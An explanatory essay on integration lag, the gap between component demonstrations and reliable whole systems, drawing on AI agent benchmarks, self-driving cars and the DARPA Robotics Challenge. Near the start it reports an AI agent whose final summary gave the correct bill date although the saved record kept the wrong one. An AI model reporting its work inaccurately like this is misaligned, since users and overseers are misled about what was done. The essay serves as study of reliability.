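# Integration Lag: From Component Demonstrations to Working Autonomous Agents

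## What integration lag is and how part scores relate to whole-task success

Integration lag is the time from when every component a job needs has been demonstrated to when a system first does the whole job reliably. It matters to engineers, evaluators and forecasters, who often have to use tests of separate abilities to judge how close a machine is to working alone.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that operate ordinary software, here through a web browser. In one task, the agent had to approve an employee's expense claim in the personnel system, enter a matching bill in the accounts, pay it, and note in a third program that the matter was closed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, approved the right claim, entered the right amounts and paid the bill in full. It earned 16 of 20 points, but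 it dated the bill 19 March instead of the required 20 March, and that error alone was enough to fail the task. The agent's log recorded the wrong date at step 124 of 210. The agent then opened the bill to edit it but never checked whether the edit had taken effect, and its final summary gave the correct date.

A *component test* measures one ability or one stage of a job, using clean inputs supplied by the tester. For example, it might test whether an agent can enter a bill when given the right supplier, amounts and date. The *whole task* is the complete job, done from start to finish by one system that has to work from its own earlier outputs. The 16 points are not component scores, because the agent earned them during its own run, working on records it had created. An *interface* is the point where one component hands data, force or control to another, together with the assumptions built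 into each about the other. *Recovery* means noticing an error during the task and repairing it before it spoils the result. The agent with the misdated bill noticed the error but did not repair it.

Integration lag is the delay, measured in years, between demonstrations of a system's parts and a whole system that works reliably. It differs from a shortfall, which is a difference in success rates on a given date, such as when an agent handles each stage of a claim 95% of the time but the full claim only 36% of the time. The length of the lag depends on what counts as "reliably", so anyone who measures it has to choose a success rate first. The lag to a system that works half the time may be far shorter than the lag to one that works 99 times in 100.

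Integration lag ends when the first reliable system exists, even if few people use it. Slow adoption after that is a separate delay. For example, a company might sell a working expense agent and still wait years for customers, because buyers have to retrain staff and satisfy auditors.

### The product estimate

The simplest way to get from part scores to the whole is to multiply them. If a job needs all of its n stages, and stage i succeeds with probability pᵢ, then

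P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

provided that failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one stage makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The result is the *product estimate*. A US military reliability handbook on the website of NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their weapon systems, traces the formula to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. Engineers often call it Lusser's law, after one of the pioneers of reliability.

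| Success per stage | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages | 50 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

If each of twenty stages has a 95% success rate, multiplying the rates gives an estimated whole-task success rate of about 36%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even at 99% per stage, the estimate drops below one half by the 69th stage. *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the same calculation to a clinical workflow in which 97.08% of calls between components succeeded. That rate implies about 86% success for a workflow with five such calls and 74% for one with ten.

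Multiplying raw part scores does not account for recovery from errors. Suppose the system catches and repairs 80% of its errors before they do harm. The error rate per stage then falls from 5% to 1%, so each stage succeeds 99% of the time, and the success rate for the whole task rises from 36% to about 82%. This large gain explains why recovery comes up in nearly every argument about how soon working components will combine into a working agent.

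How realistic is 80%? Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, sets out the calculation in full:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the share of errors that the checker catches, r is the share of caught errors that it repairs, f is the share of correct steps that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of those flagged steps that its "correction" breaks. When 95% of steps are correct, there are nineteen correct steps for every wrong one, so a checker that repairs 80% of errors loses all its benefit if it also spoils a little over 4% of the correct steps. Dastidar tested a commercial business agent on spreadsheet tasks and found that its checker caught about 20% of errors, repaired about 75% of those, and did no visible damage. In the twenty-stage example, these rates would raise whole-task success from 36% to only about 42%. They come from a vendor testing its own product,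 and from whole spreadsheets rather than single steps, so they transfer only loosely, but the combined repair rate of about 15% is far below 80%.

Repair can also come several steps after the error. Wang and colleagues model this with made-up but reasonable numbers. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 5% chance of turning an unrepaired error into an irreversible failure. Over 100 steps, about one run in ten avoids irreversible failure if the system never repairs anything, compared with about six in ten if it has a 25% chance of repair at each step.

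### How little the part scores settle

Independence is often a poor assumption. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that components share models, data, infrastructure or policy, and one fault in what they share can stop several of them at once. Without independence, the part scores fix only a range for the whole:

max(0, 1 − the sum of the failure rates) ≤ P ≤ the lowest part score

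If each stage of a twenty-stage job works 95% of the time, the whole job may succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time, depending on how the failures overlap. Over 100 runs, each stage fails five times. If all the stages fail in the same five runs, the other 95 runs succeed. If no two failures occur in the same run, the 100 failures are spread across all 100 runs and none succeeds. The part scores are the same in both cases, so they alone tell a tester almost nothing about how often the whole job works. The range is narrower for shorter jobs. With three stages at 95%, the whole job succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time.

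Even this range assumes that each part works as well inside the system as it does alone. If bill entry passes 95% of its component tests but succeeds in only 60% of real runs, the whole task can succeed in at most 60% of those runs, not 95%.

One version of the product formula needs no such assumption. It multiplies the success rate of the first stage by the success rate of the second *given that the first succeeded*, and so on down the chain. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) reports that, in a set of workflows that cross several business systems, 77.3% were still fully correct after the first subtask, 61.4% after the second, and 24.5% after the third. Dividing each figure by the one before gives conditional success rates of about 77%, 79% and 40%. The final rate may be lower because of what the earlier subtasks pass on, or because the final subtask is simply harder, and only a component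 test with clean inputs would separate the two explanations. The formula is exact, but its later factors come from runs of the assembled system, which a forecaster with only component scores does not have.

### Why parts do worse inside a system

The most common problem is that components tested on correct inputs have to work with whatever the previous stage produced in the assembled system, including its mistakes. *AgentEval* (2026) traced failures step by step through 450 test cases and found that 63% of the failing steps had inherited their error from an earlier one. Past errors can also lower the quality of later work in general. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which models had the knowledge and plan they needed, but became less accurate on later steps when wrong answers were planted in the record of their earlier ones.

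Bad inputs go undetected because they usually look like good ones. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into agents' tools. When a tool returned an explicit error message, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in 58.8%, though they reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Stages in a chain mostly fail by passing on a well-formed record with a wrong number in it.

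Interfaces also fail when both sides work as designed. In another of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to create a company as a customer in an accounting program. The program has separate customer types for companies and individuals, and chooses the type based on which name fields the user fills in. The agent filled in both a contact person's name and the company's, so the program created an individual customer. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that customer. Fifty-two steps later, a balance report showed the contact's name, the company's name in brackets and the expected $55,000, which the agent took as confirmation. The graders' checks searched for the company as a customer but didn't find it. The customer record was worth one of 33 points, but the agent lost ten points because of the mistake. A component test of invoice entry would have missed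 the problem, since the tester would have supplied a correct customer.

Parts that run together also compete for resources. A stage that runs alone can use all of the memory, but in a long job it shares that memory with everything that came before. Computer-use agents work from screenshots, which take up so much room that developers often keep only the most recent ones. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, kept twenty, and had six models resume their own failed runs at various distances after the decisive mistake. Without hints, the models noticed that something was wrong in 20% to 38% of cases, and the best model recovered in 24%. Twenty-five steps after the mistake, when the screenshot that revealed it had dropped out of memory, no model recovered. Every case began with an error that the same model had already missed once, which partly explains the low overall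 rates but is a weaker explanation for the drop to zero.

Agents can fail to attend to information even when they still have it in memory. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study of web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks. When the same tasks were placed inside a longer history of interaction, the agents succeeded less than 10% of the time. They still had the necessary information, but they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

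### Why a whole can beat the product estimate

The effects described in the last few paragraphs lower whole-task success below the product estimate, while recovery and alternative routes raise it. If a job can go through either of two routes with success rates r₁ and r₂, and their failures are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). Two such routes at 80% each give 96%, but two that rely on the same model and the same data may give little more than 80%. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that corrupted messages between cooperating agents over 29,000 runs. Teams with a flat structure still finished 53% of their tasks, because the evidence could reach its destination by another path. Teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy finished about 3%.

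Whole-task success is also higher than the product of the stage scores when failures are concentrated in a few hard cases. Suppose that 5% of expense claims arrive with an illegible receipt, and that these claims fail at every stage while all others succeed. Each stage then scores 95%, and so does the whole job, whether it has three stages or twenty. Real failures cluster too, though less neatly. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models through chains of up to twenty linked software tasks in several simulated business environments. In the longest chains, the most common failure was to do all the work correctly and then deliver a wrong or incomplete answer. Of the 169 failures of this type, 167 came from just two environments.

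The *composition gap* is the observed whole-task success rate minus the product estimate, and it can be positive or negative. A small pilot in *Planner-as-Router* (2026) found 27.8% success where multiplication predicted 43.1%, a gap of about −15 points. Wan and colleagues found 72.7% for one model where multiplication predicted about 35%, though lenient grading of the long chains explains part of the difference. The term resembles the "compositionality gap" that Albayaydh and colleagues take from research on reasoning, but that gap compares success on the composed task with success on the sub-tasks themselves. If each stage of a twenty-stage job succeeds 95% of the time and the whole job succeeds 36% of the time, the compositionality gap is large but the composition gap is zero, because multiplication predicts 36%.

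Good recovery may offset bad interfaces, so a gap near zero does not show that failures are independent. A system with a positive gap can still be unreliable. The model that scored about 38 points above its estimate failed more than a quarter of its long chains.

To convert a shortfall into a delay, we also need to know the rate of improvement. Suppose a firm wants its twenty-stage job to succeed 90% of the time. With independent failures and no recovery, the error rate per stage has to fall from 5% to about 0.5%, or a little over three halvings. That would take more than three years if error rates halve every year, or about thirteen months if they halve every four months. If most errors occur at the interfaces, better scores on the component tests may not shorten the wait at all.

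## Self-driving cars: from the DARPA races to driverless taxis

A computer steered a minivan across the United States in 1995, but the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020. Between those dates, universities, race organizers, regulators and companies published figures that show fairly well what worked at each point and what was still missing.

### From steering to city traffic

Two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode in the minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Their program used camera images to find the center of the lane from painted markings, road edges, ruts and the car in front. It steered for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, according to The Robot Report. The researchers took the wheel because of new pavement without lane markings, low sun and shadows, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). They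 also worked the throttle and brake, as the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* notes. The 98.2% therefore measures only one component, steering, on a trip where people also watched for hazards.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, set out to test the whole vehicle. DARPA (2006) told Congress that research on individual components was valuable, but that a race would emphasize full-system integration. In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles started a 142-mile desert course. Carnegie Mellon's entry went farthest, 7.4 miles. It was six inches off on a switchback and ran aground with its outside tires over the edge, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that the best vehicles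 had kept up speeds that no one had demonstrated before. But they could not drive that fast off road for long without a mistake that ended the run.

DARPA held the race again 18 months later, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 starters finished, and all but two went farther than the best vehicle of 2004. According to DARPA's list of distances, the 23 vehicles covered about 1,100 miles in total and 18 stopped short, or roughly one race-ending failure every 60 miles.

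Short tests before the 2005 race predicted the teams' ranking well but were a poor guide to whether a vehicle would finish. DARPA first tried the vehicles on a course of about 200 meters, then on a 2.5-mile track with a narrow gate, a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked GPS. Results on both correlated well with results in the desert. But DARPA sent only the 23 best performers to the desert, and more than three-quarters of them failed to finish.

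The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added moving obstacles, which neither desert race had. It was held on a 60-mile course through a closed air base in California, at speeds of up to 30 miles per hour. The vehicles had to merge, park, take turns at four-way stops and find a way around blocked roads. Of 89 teams, eleven qualified and six finished (DARPA, 2014), three of them with minor human intervention. DARPA put thirty cars with professional drivers on the course alongside the robots, and a chase vehicle with an emergency stop followed each robot. Scientific American noted at the time that the course had no pedestrians looking at their iPods and no unpredictable cab drivers. In Washington Technology's *Pedal to the metal* (2008), Chris Urmson, who helped build the winning car, listed some of the remaining difficulties: traffic lights differ from one intersection to the next, pedestrians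 can move in any direction, and drivers in dense traffic negotiate by eye contact and gesture.

DARPA also gave the teams a map of the course two days ahead, the kind of clean input that a component test supplies. Even so, maps caused trouble at the interfaces between software components. In a qualifying run, the eventual winner, a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss, stopped at a corner for about 20 seconds because its team had drawn some lanes wrongly in the map. The error did not affect Boss's own navigation, but another part of the software used the same lane shapes to predict where other cars would go, and it wrongly predicted that they would enter Boss's lane. A recovery routine then tried other short moves until Boss got past the corner. Urmson and colleagues call this ability to handle abnormal situations and glitches an essential part of Boss's success.

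### Driverless rides and a driverless service

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and later renamed it Waymo. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in one of its cars through part of Austin, Texas, in what is usually counted as the first fully driverless ride on public roads. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an institute that US insurers fund. Growth was slow at first, and Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver only in early 2023, with two collisions of the kind reported to the police.

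Mapping and remote assistance were two of the developments in the interval. The 1995 minivan had no digital map, whereas Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). With a detailed map, the car does not have to work out every lane and intersection as it drives, but the service is limited to mapped areas. With remote assistance, off-site staff help a car that has stopped because it cannot resolve a situation. This lets a company run cars without drivers before the software can handle everything by itself.

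Waymo's driverless service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet has roughly 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf (2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*) calculates from state data that passengers took about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June.

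The cars' reliability depends on which event counts as a failure. The table converts the figures from Hubbard and Waymo into miles per event. The first two rows cover California from July to September 2026, and the others cover five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Event | Waymo, miles per event | Human drivers, miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote assistance | about 200 | does not apply |
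| Any collision, however minor | about 166,000 | no comparable figure |
| Crash with a reported injury | about 1.5 million | about 265,000 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 90 million | about 4.8 million |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be almost three times as high, but that would still be far below the human rate. Waymo computed these comparisons itself from federally required crash reports. IIHS sorted the 2021 to 2024 reports independently and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% below the human rate. Waymo's rate was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and no lower in Austin, where it had driven relatively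 little.

### Why 99.999% can take longer than 99%

A car that drives 99% of miles without a failure fails once every 100 miles, or several times a week for someone who commutes 50 miles a day. At 99.999%, it fails once every 100,000 miles, or about once every eight years for the same commuter. Cutting the failure rate from 50% of miles to 1% takes between five and six halvings, while cutting it from 1% to 0.001% takes about ten. Even if every halving took equally long, the second stretch would last almost twice as long as the first.

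Later halvings also tend to be slower because engineers learn from failures, which become scarcer. The 1995 minivan covered about 320 miles a day. At that pace, a car that fails every 100 miles produces ten failures to study in about three days, while one that fails every 100,000 miles takes more than eight years. A fleet shortens the wait. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026, or a million miles in less than three days. But a company can run thousands of cars without drivers only once the cars rarely fail, and until then it has to pay someone to sit behind each wheel.

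The causes of failure also become more varied. If missing lane markings cause half of all failures, solving that one problem halves the failure rate. But if the remaining failures come from a thousand equally rare events, engineers have to solve 500 problems to halve the rate again, and they may not have seen most of them yet. Engineers call these rare events the *long tail*. Boss's builders found one such fault, a 2-millimeter gash in a cable that cut off the car's electrical power, by running the car for hours at a time in endurance tests. Short tests of separate functions would probably have missed it.

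The company then has to show that its cars are safe enough. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles. An equally safe car would have a 5% chance of driving 14 million miles without such a crash, so a company needs about that many miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, and more if one occurs. Waymo had one million driverless miles in early 2023. Even if its cars had been as safe in 2020 as they are now, Waymo could not have shown this from their driverless record for several more years. Simulation and miles with a safety driver help, but they provide evidence about a somewhat different system.

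### Forecasts and the Lee–Avent bet

Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that the Carnegie Mellon researchers had expected fully autonomous driving 10 to 20 years after their 1995 trip. The Phoenix service came five years after the end of that range. In 2015 Pomerleau expected commercial vehicles in another five or ten years, which proved correct. In 2019 Elon Musk forecast a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. The Next Web reported that the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied by predicting zero, and Brooks was right.

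The journalist Timothy B. Lee set out the terms of another wager, with fellow journalist Ryan Avent, in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010). Avent, whose infant daughter would turn 16 in 2026, thought that self-driving cars would arrive before then. Lee bet $500 that on her 16th birthday it would not be "possible and legal" for someone without a driver's license to get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give an address in Philadelphia, take a nap, and wake up there three to four hours later. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, which ruled out research prototypes and limited regulatory trials, and nobody could help guide it from inside or remotely. Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026 and announced the result the next month in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

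Lee's broader forecast was too pessimistic, though. Lee doubted that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s, but Phoenix had them in 2020. Avent lost mainly on the details of the terms, which required a long trip between two particular cities. The ban on remote help is also stricter than it looks. Washington and Philadelphia are about 140 miles apart, and at the Californian rate a car would stop for assistance at least once on about half of such trips. Freeway miles may need less help than city streets, and it is debatable whether the help amounts to guiding. Even if a service sold that trip every day, the two sides could still dispute whether it met the terms.

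Lee was nearly right about the technical problem. In a 2010 reply to readers, Lee called driving on typical roads in normal circumstances practically solved, said that the failure modes were the hard part, and guessed that software might match human drivers sometime in the 2020s.

### How long was the lag?

The answer depends on what counts as "working". The table counts from the Urban Challenge in 2007.

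| What "working" means | When a system first did it | Years after 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger rides alone on public roads | 2015 | 8 |
| Members of the public can hail a driverless taxi in one city | 2020 | 13 |
| Driverless cars crash less often than people over tens of millions of miles | 2024 | 17 |
| A passenger can sleep from Washington to Philadelphia with no remote help | not by March 2026 | more than 18 |

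An even stricter standard is Level 5 on the car industry's automation scale, which requires a car to drive without human input under all conditions. IIHS wrote in July 2026 that no such car exists. According to codinghorror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer John Carmack has bet $10,000, which goes to charity, that people will be able to ride in a Level 5 car commercially in major cities by January 2030.

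The starting date is also debatable, because Urmson's list shows that some of the needed components were still missing in 2007. If reading traffic lights and predicting pedestrians took another five years, the lag to the Phoenix service was eight years rather than thirteen. Counting from 1995 gives 25 years, but that overstates the lag, because the minivan had demonstrated only steering. For most purposes the Phoenix service is the best end point, because it was the first time a company trusted the whole system enough to sell rides to strangers. The later date is better for forecasters who need proof of safety.

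### Did regulation cause the delay?

One could object that the cars were ready much earlier but regulators and lawyers held them back. Lee made a version of this argument in 2010, predicting that juries would punish carmakers heavily for crashes, that regulators would fear blame for deaths caused by cars they had approved, and that serious policy debate would start only once prototypes had good safety records. Lee thought 16 years might be enough to solve either the technical or the legal problem, but not to solve one after the other.

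Regulation has delayed some launches. California approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August 2026, and the company had opened the service to the public by September 2, so it was probably waiting for permission. But Denver and Tampa, where California's regulator has no authority, opened at the same time.

The earlier record fits the objection less well. Waymo had permission to carry the public in Phoenix from 2020, but it did not reach a million driverless miles until early 2023. Some of that slowness was the company's own caution, and the pandemic cannot have helped. But caution is hard to separate from integration when it is unclear whether the whole system works. A less cautious public might have accepted driverless taxis in, say, 2017, with more crashes, which would have shortened the lag by lowering the standard for "reliably".

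Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but it was the wrong response in the rare situation where a person was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

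Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, or about once every 200 miles. Regulation can't explain these stops, because the company already had permission to drive there.

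## Disaster-response robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge

After its car races, DARPA held a contest for robots that could work where people cannot. In March 2011, radiation at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan kept workers from reaching a valve that could have vented hydrogen, which later exploded. In 2012 DARPA invited teams to build robots that could do this kind of job under human supervision. It tested similar abilities as separate tasks in 2013 and in one continuous run in 2015, which allows a rare comparison between component tests and a whole task.

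### Separate tasks, then a single run

At the Trials in Florida in December 2013, 16 teams attempted eight tasks. The robots had to drive a utility vehicle and get out of it, cross rough terrain, clear debris from a doorway, open a series of doors, climb an industrial ladder, cut through a wall, connect a fire hose and close leaking valves. According to DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013), teams had 30 minutes for each task, and the organizers varied the speed of the link between robot and operators. The robots had power cords, and safety ropes kept them from hitting the ground. Ackerman's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* describes teams that used tape measures to put their robots in exactly the right starting position.

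The Finals, held in California in June 2015, gave each robot an hour to do eight tasks in a single run, without cords or ropes. The tasks were driving a vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, doing a surprise task, crossing debris or rough ground, and climbing stairs. Twenty-three teams competed. Each team had two runs, and the better one counted, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015).

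The operators worked out of sight of the course. According to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), which describes one of the competing robots, DARPA used a device to degrade communications between the operators and the robot. One link was reliable but slow, at about 9,600 bits per second, and another was fast but worked only part of the time. A 100-kilobyte photograph would take well over a minute to cross the slow link.

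Three teams completed all eight tasks. DRC-Hubo, a humanoid robot from the South Korean university KAIST, was the fastest at 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Robots from IHMC, a research institute in Florida, and from Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue team took about 50 and 55 minutes. A person could finish in under five minutes, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), which describes IHMC's work since the contest.

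Most of the strong teams at the 2015 Finals had also scored well at the 2013 Trials, but the winner, KAIST, had not. SCHAFT, a Japanese company, led the Trials with 27 of 32 points but withdrew to work on a commercial product. The next four teams earned 14 to 20 points, and all four scored seven or eight out of eight at the Finals, according to DARPA's standings. Six teams with 8 to 11 points at the Trials scored from two to eight at the Finals. One of these was KAIST, which earned 8 points at the Trials and then made significant changes to its robot.

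Averages across teams would have been a much worse guide. In their better runs, the 23 teams earned about half of the available points. If every robot had an independent 50% chance of completing each task, only one in 256 would complete all eight, yet three of the 23 did. Failures were concentrated in the weaker robots, with seven teams scoring at least seven points and four scoring none.

### An easier course than DARPA first planned

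DARPA (2012) originally outlined a harder challenge, with controls simple enough for operators who were not robot experts, but warned that the tasks would probably change. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reviewed the changes task by task and found that only the door task had kept its original difficulty.

| Outlined in 2012 | Required at the 2015 Finals |
|---|---|
| Get into an unmodified vehicle, drive it and get out | Drive and get out, with the robot already seated and modifications allowed |
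| Cross rubble, and separately clear debris from an entryway | Cross either a patch of debris or a path of cinder blocks |
| Open a door | Open a door |
| Climb an industrial ladder and cross a walkway | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete panel or framed wall | Cut a small hole around a marked circle |
| Find a leaking pipe among several and close its valve | Turn the only valve on the course |
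| Replace a cooling pump | Pull down a switch, or move a plug to another socket |

DARPA also relaxed its rule on falls. In June 2014 it announced that nobody could help a robot that fell or got stuck, but at the Finals people lifted fallen robots back onto their feet and the team took a ten-minute penalty. The three perfect runs appear to have needed no such help, so the change probably mattered more to lower-ranked teams. But IHMC's robot had fallen twice the day before its perfect run, and technicians repaired it for a second attempt that a real disaster might not have allowed.

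### When one task spoils the next

Some failures at the Finals would not have shown up in separate tests. CHIMP, Tartan Rescue's robot with legs and tank-like tracks, opened the door and started through with its arms still stretched in front. The floor inside sloped two or three degrees differently from the ground outside, and the robot toppled. The outstretched arms became a problem when the robot crossed the threshold, so a test that stopped once the door was open would have missed it. CHIMP was the only robot at the Finals that got back up after a fall. It finished with less than five minutes left, so a ten-minute penalty would have prevented its perfect score.

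DRC-Hubo knocked a spare drill to the floor while reaching for another. The fallen drill blocked its path to the next task, so the robot had to turn around and push it away with its knees. The next task was the surprise task, which that day was moving a plug. IEEE Spectrum timed it at 13 and a half minutes, the slowest of the eight tasks, although much of the delay came from the plug itself.

Damage also carried over to later tasks. MIT's robot broke a forearm in a fall on the first day, and the team had to skip the drill task because its method needed both hands.

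### Why well-practiced abilities failed

*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own reports of what went wrong. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a *reset* (physical help from a person). The robots moved too slowly to lose their balance from speed alone, but hurrying caused their operators to make mistakes. The operators had practiced for months, so the contest also fell short of DARPA's aim of robots that non-experts could control.

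The reports were voluntary, and Atkeson and colleagues were competitors. Their team, WPI-CMU, came seventh, just outside the group whose operators they singled out. Still, they were frank about their own team's errors.

Small physical differences also caused trouble. KAIST had practiced with a slightly shorter drill bit than the one at the Finals. The robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the ground level by 4 centimeters and fell as it came off the rough terrain. WPI-CMU had to change settings that were stable throughout its tests, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. In an earlier DARPA program on legged robots, teams often found that behaviors that worked well in their own labs became erratic on an "identical" setup at a DARPA site.

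IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that survived extensive testing, both in simulation and on real robots in replicas of the course. One of these bugs contributed to IHMC's fall on the stairs. Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more simulation would have helped much, because simulations leave out things like worn joints, leaking oil and changes in friction. They thought more time on the real robot would have helped.

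The hardware broke often. These three teams used versions of Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics, and WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for hours or at most days between failures. Its electric forearms were so unreliable that they rarely both worked at the same time. WPI-CMU had nevertheless chosen to use the drill with two hands, because when both arms worked, this was more reliable than using one.

A made-up example shows why that was a mistake. Suppose that each forearm works 70% of the time, independently of the other. A two-handed method that succeeds 95% of the time when both arms work would succeed only 47% of the time overall. A one-handed method that can use either arm, and succeeds 80% of the time when at least one works, would succeed 73% of the time overall. The two-handed method would still score higher in a component test with two working arms. IHMC used one hand and completed the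 drill task on both days.

### How WPI-CMU avoided falls

WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, was the only one to attempt every task on both days without a fall or a reset. It scored 14 of 16 points. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a strategy of going slowly enough to limit the risk of falling while still finishing within the hour. The robot could take a step in 0.8 seconds, but at the Finals each step took four seconds. The slow pace let the operators stop the robot at any point, as they did when a foot landed across two cinder blocks. The first run ended about 30 seconds before the time limit.

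The team's software also tried to predict falls. It tracked the *capture point*, the spot on the ground where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest, and corrected it for outside forces:

corrected capture point = c + v√(z/g) + Δ

Here c is the robot's center of mass projected onto the ground, v is its horizontal velocity, z is its height, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Δ is the shift caused by an outside force and any error in the robot's model of its own mass. If the center of mass is 1 meter high and drifts backward at 10 centimeters per second, the capture point is about 3 centimeters behind it. If the robot weighs 1,500 newtons and a wall pushes it backward with a force of 75 newtons, Δ adds another 5 centimeters.

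During manipulation tasks, the software froze the robot's pose whenever this point left a safe area between and under the feet. The balance controller kept running while a person worked out what to do. On the second day, the right forearm failed just as the robot began to cut the wall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backward, but the software stopped the motion in time. The team did not score on that task, but the robot went on to the next one.

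Two runs by one team are weak evidence for its whole strategy, but early error detection has more support than going slowly. IHMC had a similar alarm, which beeped when the capture point was off by 2 centimeters and stopped the arms at 4. The team credited the alarm with preventing some falls. IHMC also found that its robot fell less often when it walked faster, because operators who were less afraid of a fall behaved differently. KAIST practiced without safety cables for more than a month for much the same reason.

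### Hidden human help and demonstration videos

People and robots shared the work at the Finals. In the valve task, a WPI-CMU operator sent the robot to the right area and drew a line over the valve in a camera image, and the software then located the valve precisely. In the driving task, the operator steered while the robot held a steady speed. KAIST's operators marked where to cut, and their robot, DRC-Hubo, cut the circle by itself. *Collaborative Autonomy Between High-level Behaviors and Human Operators for Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Romay, Kohlbrecher and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which an operator placed a virtual model of an object over the robot's sensor data, and the robot used the model to plan its approach and grasp.

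In general, the robots balanced and planned their steps, while people located objects and corrected mistakes. When everything went well, the operators typically only located objects, according to Atkeson and colleagues. But the developers had also made many decisions in advance, since most robots carried just one plan for each task. DARPA had hoped for robots that could obey a command like "Close the valve," but no robot at the Finals could be told to turn a particular valve and then find it on a map and choose a suitable method.

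Lost connections showed how much the robots depended on people. WPI-CMU's robot stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes when its link failed, and CHIMP crashed its vehicle on a day when it lost communications while driving. Both teams could have programmed a response in advance, as Atkeson and colleagues admit about their own team, WPI-CMU.

Spectators saw a robot that appeared to work alone. A demonstration video can give the same impression, and it can also leave out failed attempts. If a robot succeeds 30% of the time, a team that films ten attempts has a 97% chance of recording at least one success. Scoring at the Finals had a milder version of this effect, since a robot with a 50% chance of finishing each run had a 75% chance of finishing at least one of two.

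A viewer therefore needs to know how many attempts the team made, who located the objects, whether anyone tidied the scene between steps, and who set up the test. KAIST's practice runs averaged about 30 minutes, while its winning run on DARPA's course took more than 44. Compilations of failures are no more representative. IEEE Spectrum's video of robots falling over at the Finals, which drew 1.4 million views in a month, left out the robots that did not fall.

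### Would more contests have brought fast gains?

DARPA had never planned another contest after the Finals, but Atkeson and colleagues expected dramatic improvements if it held more, as it had done with cars. Popular Science called the Finals a failure but also compared them to the first car race, in 2004, and wanted a sequel in which every robot had to fall and get up.

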